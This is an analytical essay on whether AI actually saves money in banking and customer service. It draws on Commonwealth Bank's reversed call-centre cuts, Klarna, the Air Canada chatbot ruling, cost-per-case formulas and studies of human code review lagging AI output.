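An outside audit can test how an AI system treats people, but it rarely tests the business's reason for buying it, which is often that software costs less than staff. Someone has to check that claim too. At Commonwealth Bank of Australia in 2025, call centre workers found the mistake, and the bank had told some of them they were no longer needed.

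### Forty-five jobs and a claim about calls

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank announced job cuts in its call centres. O'Neill (2025), in *Cba To Axe Call Centre Jobs In Ai Fuelled Reductions*, reported that the bank did not disclose the number. The Finance Sector Union, which represents bank staff, counted 90 job cuts. It said that 45 of them were in direct banking and were due to a new voice bot that answers customers' calls.

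The bank claimed that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*. That is about nine calls per working day for each of the 45 jobs. If a call takes ten minutes, including the notes afterwards, 2,000 calls are about 333 hours of work, enough for ten full-time staff. Even a generous allowance for breaks and quiet periods would not bring that to 45. The bank may have expected the bot to take more calls later, but the figure it gave looks too small to justify the job cuts.

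The staff had better information. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, calls were increasing, and the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The union called the bank's claim a lie, but both accounts could be true. If the bot takes 2,000 calls a week while customers make 3,000 more, staff have 1,000 more to answer than before. To decide how many staff it needed, the bank had to forecast total calls as well as measure how many the bot could handle.

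The union said the bank repeatedly refused to be open about call volumes, so it took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The bank backed down before the next hearing, scheduled for 25 August, apparently without a ruling against it. The commission probably still influenced the bank's decision, because the bank would have had to defend its figures to someone who could question them.

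The bank told Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The union said managers admitted they had not properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months. The bank apologised and let the 45 workers keep their jobs, move within the bank or leave with a redundancy payment.

The union had an interest in keeping its members' jobs and relied on what they told it, but the bank's admission makes the union's account credible. The bank was also paying for the overtime, so a manager could have found the contradiction by comparing the payroll with the redundancy list.

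Kathryn Sullivan, who had worked at the bank for 25 years, helped test the chatbot's answers and then lost her job. She chose not to return, ITPro reported. When she confronted the board at the bank's annual meeting, the chairman, Paul O'Malley, replied, "We made a mistake", according to Michael West Media's *Worker who lost job to chatbot confronts bank bosses*. The bank's apologies, as reported, did not identify who had approved the assessment.

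Staff can usefully oversee a system that is taking over their work, because they see the work it leaves them. But the bank's staff could report on the calls only because they were still answering them. If the bank had replaced the whole team at once, the main evidence of a mistake would have been customers waiting on hold.

### Klarna's partial return to human agents

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, also changed its mind, but less than many accounts suggest. In February 2024, it announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer service chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total, according to CX Dive. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that the company had paused hiring for more than a year while it developed its AI.

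In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that this had lowered quality, Fortune (2025) reported. He wanted customers to always be able to speak to a person. The company began testing a scheme in which people log in and work remotely, much as Uber drivers do. The pilot had two agents, according to DevX.

The scheme was meant to replace a few thousand agents Klarna already outsourced, so it would not necessarily take work back from the AI. A spokesperson told Fortune that Klarna still did not replace employees who left, apart from hiring freelance agents for the scheme. In November 2025 the company said its AI agent did the work of 853 full-time staff, up from 700 at the start of the year, according to CXM's *AI-Powered Bank Klarna Shows off the Power of Intelligence* (2025).

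Klarna also reported that response times had improved by 82% since the launch and that repeat issues had fallen by 25%. These figures are hard to reconcile with lower quality, unless quality fell mainly in the difficult cases. For example, if 90 customers in 100 want to know when a payment is due and ten are disputing a payment for shoes that never arrived, an AI that answers the 90 in a minute would greatly improve the average response time, even if it failed to resolve the ten disputes. All the figures come from Klarna, so outsiders can't tell whether this happened.

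Siemiatkowski had a commercial reason to act, because customers who dislike Klarna's service can pay another way. No union or tribunal forced the company to act. Commercial pressure is weaker on a bank that has frozen a customer's account, because she can't move her money elsewhere.

### What Air Canada's chatbot promised

Customers can sometimes make a company pay for its software's mistake. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket date, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied within a week of the first booking, but the airline refused the discount. One of its representatives later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

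The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) records the airline's argument that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

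Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers did not have to check one part of a website against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, but Moffatt still won because the claim depended on what the chatbot had said and whether Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. That is much easier to prove than an error in a credit score. Moffatt also had a screenshot, whereas a customer who gets a wrong answer from a voice bot usually has only her memory of the call. The bank may have a recording.

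The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it applied an ordinary test for negligent misrepresentation, so a company elsewhere would be unwise to try the same defence. It took 15 months from the first flight to recover less than C$1,000. Most people would probably have given up, and the company would have kept the money.

### What one automated case saves

A business can estimate what it saves when AI handles a case:

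net saving = staff cost − AI cost − (share reviewed × review cost) − (share of errors left × cost of an error)

Suppose a clerk costs £5 per case and the AI costs £0.50. Staff review 10% of the AI's cases at £3 each, and 1.88% of all cases still end in an error, as in the earlier example in which reviewers checked a random tenth. If an error costs £100, the net saving is:

£5 − £0.50 − £0.30 − £1.88 = £2.32

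At 10,000 cases a day, the bank saves £23,200 daily. If an error costs £250 instead, errors cost £4.70 per case, and the bank loses £0.50 per case, or £5,000 a day. It breaks even when an error costs about £223.

The result therefore depends heavily on the cost of an error, which is the figure managers are least likely to know when they make the decision. They can find the staff cost in the payroll and the AI cost on an invoice, but the cost of an error depends on complaints, refunds and customer losses that come months later.

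This formula is unfair to the AI, because it assumes that clerks never make mistakes. To correct it, add the cost of the errors that staff would have made:

| Share of cases staff get wrong | Saving if an error costs £100 | Saving if an error costs £250 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | £2.32 | −£0.50 |
| 1% | £3.32 | £2.00 |
| 1.88% | £4.20 | £4.20 |
| 3% | £5.32 | £7.00 |

If the staff get 1.88% of cases wrong, the same as the AI after review, the cost of an error doesn't affect the choice between them. If the staff get 3% wrong, the case for automating gets stronger as errors become more expensive. A bank should therefore measure its staff's error rate before replacing them, because afterwards it will have no baseline for checking a manager's claims of improvement.

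It also matters who pays for mistakes. Suppose each mistake costs a customer £250, but only a quarter of the customers complain and the bank compensates only them. The average error then costs the bank £62.50. Even if clerks never made mistakes, the bank's accounts would show a saving of about £3 per case, although the system costs the bank and its customers together more than it saves.

Adopting AI can also create extra work. Companies often judge a bot by its containment rate, the share of contacts it finishes without passing them to staff. *The AI-powered bank*, by the consulting firm McKinsey, warns that a bot with a 90% containment rate can still raise the cost per contact if customers call back because it did not solve their problem. McKinsey also describes a "surge-and-retreat pattern", in which a company quickly lays off staff because of AI, service suffers, and the company has to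 bring people back.

The warning is sound, though it takes many repeat calls to cancel the saving. Suppose 1,000 customers call, and answering them all would take £5,000 of staff time. The bot costs £500 and passes 100 calls to staff, which costs another £500. If repeat calls take staff twice as long because the customers are now angry, the bank breaks even when 400 of the other 900 call back. Fewer repeat calls could still cause trouble if the bank had already dismissed the staff who would take them.

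### Oversight as the largest running cost

In the example, review costs £0.30 per case and the AI costs £0.50, but real oversight may be much more expensive. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) estimates that for a customer service agent in banking, human oversight accounts for 70% to 75% of the running costs that rise with the number of cases. The charge for using the language model is often only 20% to 25%.

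With the invented prices, the bank would have to review half its cases to reach a 75% share. Review would then cost £1.50 per case. If reviewers again caught 60% of the errors in the cases they saw, 1.4% of all cases would still end in an error. With errors at £100 each, the saving would fall from £2.32 to £1.60, less than a third of the £5 the bank might have hoped to save.

Having a reviewer check 1,000 random cases costs £3,000 and stops 12 errors, or £250 per error, so random review pays for itself only when errors cost more than that. If triggers send reviewers the riskier cases, as in the earlier example, the same £3,000 stops 60 errors at £50 each. Wei You Pan of MongoDB, a database company, argues in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that requiring human approval too often undermines the savings, and that the industry needs evidence on where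 intervention catches serious problems and where it only adds delay.

The danger is that a manager who wants a better result will cut review, the biggest cost. If the bank stopped all review, its running costs would fall at once, but the cost of the extra errors might appear much later, in the complaints budget. McKinsey suggests redesigning the work so that fewer cases need review, which is better than reviewing fewer of the cases that do.

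McKinsey gives a more hopeful example, in which the cost of opening a bank account could fall from $50–$150 per customer to $10–$30, even with five to seven agents and two to four teams of people overseeing them. The example is illustrative and rests on standard benchmarks, not one bank's results. McKinsey also advises companies on adopting these systems. McKinsey's *Is that AI agent worth it?* describes a survey in which 93% of respondents had exceeded their AI budgets, so forecasts of savings deserve some caution.

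The formula also omits fixed costs, such as cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. If these came to £150,000 a year, a bank saving £2.32 per case would need about 65,000 cases a year to recover them. A small bank may never have that many.

### When output grows faster than review

The best evidence on what happens to checking when AI speeds up work comes from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' productivity within a year, measured by the number of code changes each engineer completed. The company paid for AI coding tools without a spending limit.

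It reached the target after ten months. The average developer submitted 44.3 changes in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. He and colleagues compared each developer's output with their earlier output, allowed for trends that affected everyone, and estimated that AI accounted for an increase of about 1.5 times. The developers chose when to start using the tools, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

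The total number of changes rose further, to 3.1 times the earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. The company filled the gap mostly with software:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 changes the company made before the target, about 11 had no human review. By April 2026 it was making 310 changes in the same time, and about 99 had no human review, nine times as many. Human reviewers approved about half of all changes without commenting, both before and after the target. Some of them may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, but the target counted completed changes and would not have shown if reviewers had stopped reading.

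Code quality did not obviously collapse. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss some defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. Spending on one of the tools rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and the cost per change rose more than tenfold. A bank that assumes AI will always cost £0.50 per case could therefore be wrong even if the model's price falls.

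*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers a larger sample of 54,000 to 162,000 code changes per quarter. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, and the median gap between these and AI-written changes was 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so a small number of very productive people probably caused it. Among "fleet operators", who appear to run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

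AI tools also increased the amount of code more than the amount of finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with similar developers a year earlier. After adopting three generations of AI tools, developers saved 180% more batches of code, but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. In four app stores, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of new apps did not rise.

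Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. Suppose a release takes 30 hours of writing and 20 hours of review and other work that people still do. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the release takes 23 hours instead of 50, so the team can produce about 2.2 times as much. Even if the writing took no time, the team could produce only 2.5 times as much. A bank that automated the drafting of loan decisions would face the same kind of limit if people still had to check them.

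The study couldn't directly measure software quality and did not cover software that companies build for their own use, which includes much of what banks write. Its figures may not apply to call centres either. But it gives good reason to distrust a business case that counts the work at only one stage, as Commonwealth Bank did when it counted the calls its bot had removed.

### The case for adopting AI quickly

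A bank that delays adopting AI also takes risks. Its clerks make mistakes that it may never have measured, customers wait until Monday for answers they could have had on Saturday night, and thieves move money while alerts sit in a queue. If staff get 3% of cases wrong and each error costs £250, the bank in the example forgoes £7 per case while it delays, and some of that loss falls on its customers.

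McKinsey estimates that AI could cut banks' costs by up to 20%, but expects competition to take away most of the gain, according to Computer Weekly's *Banks’ AI cost-cutting benefits won’t last, will ‘erode’ profits*. That is a poor reason for banks to avoid AI, because customers benefit if rivals pass their savings on through lower fees or better interest rates. A bank that hasn't cut its costs would have to match those prices anyway.

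Customers may use AI too. Crosman, in *Customer use of AI agents will depress profits*, reports McKinsey's estimate that global bank profits could fall by $170 billion if banks don't change their business models. About $23 trillion sits in accounts that pay almost no interest, and customers' AI agents could move it to accounts that pay more. If agents moved a tenth of that money to accounts paying two percentage points more, banks would owe an extra $46 billion a year in interest. The threat is plausible, and cheaper call centres would do little to prevent it.

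BCG, another consulting firm, forecasts that agents could raise banks' profitability by 30%. Consultants earn money from projects like these, and results so far have been less impressive. Nearly 80% of companies use generative AI and a similar share report no significant effect on their profits, according to an American Banker opinion piece that even presents McKinsey's case for agents.

The software company's results are a better argument for starting early. Developers who had used AI for three months produced about 1.5 times as much as before, and those who had used it for nine months produced about twice as much. If people need months of practice, a bank that starts a year late could stay behind for some time. But the tools also improved over those months, and He and colleagues could not separate the effect of better models from other trends. A late starter with better tools might catch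 up quickly.

A bank can adopt AI early without immediately dismissing staff. Suppose each of Commonwealth Bank's 45 employees cost A$90,000 a year. Keeping them for six months while the bot ran would have cost about A$2 million. The bank would have learned whether total calls were falling and how the bot's error rate compared with the staff's, and would have had people ready to take over if the bot failed. Waiting costs more when a system replaces thousands of people, but a mistaken decision to replace them also does more harm.

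The same six months would give the bank time to settle who is responsible for the system, which some UK firms left until after launch. The bank should also decide who will check the forecast. The manager who promised the savings has a reason to count the calls the bot answered and overlook the overtime, so internal audit could compare the promised savings with payroll, complaints and refunds. The bank would need to do this before the redundancies take effect, because some dismissed staff, like Sullivan, won't return.
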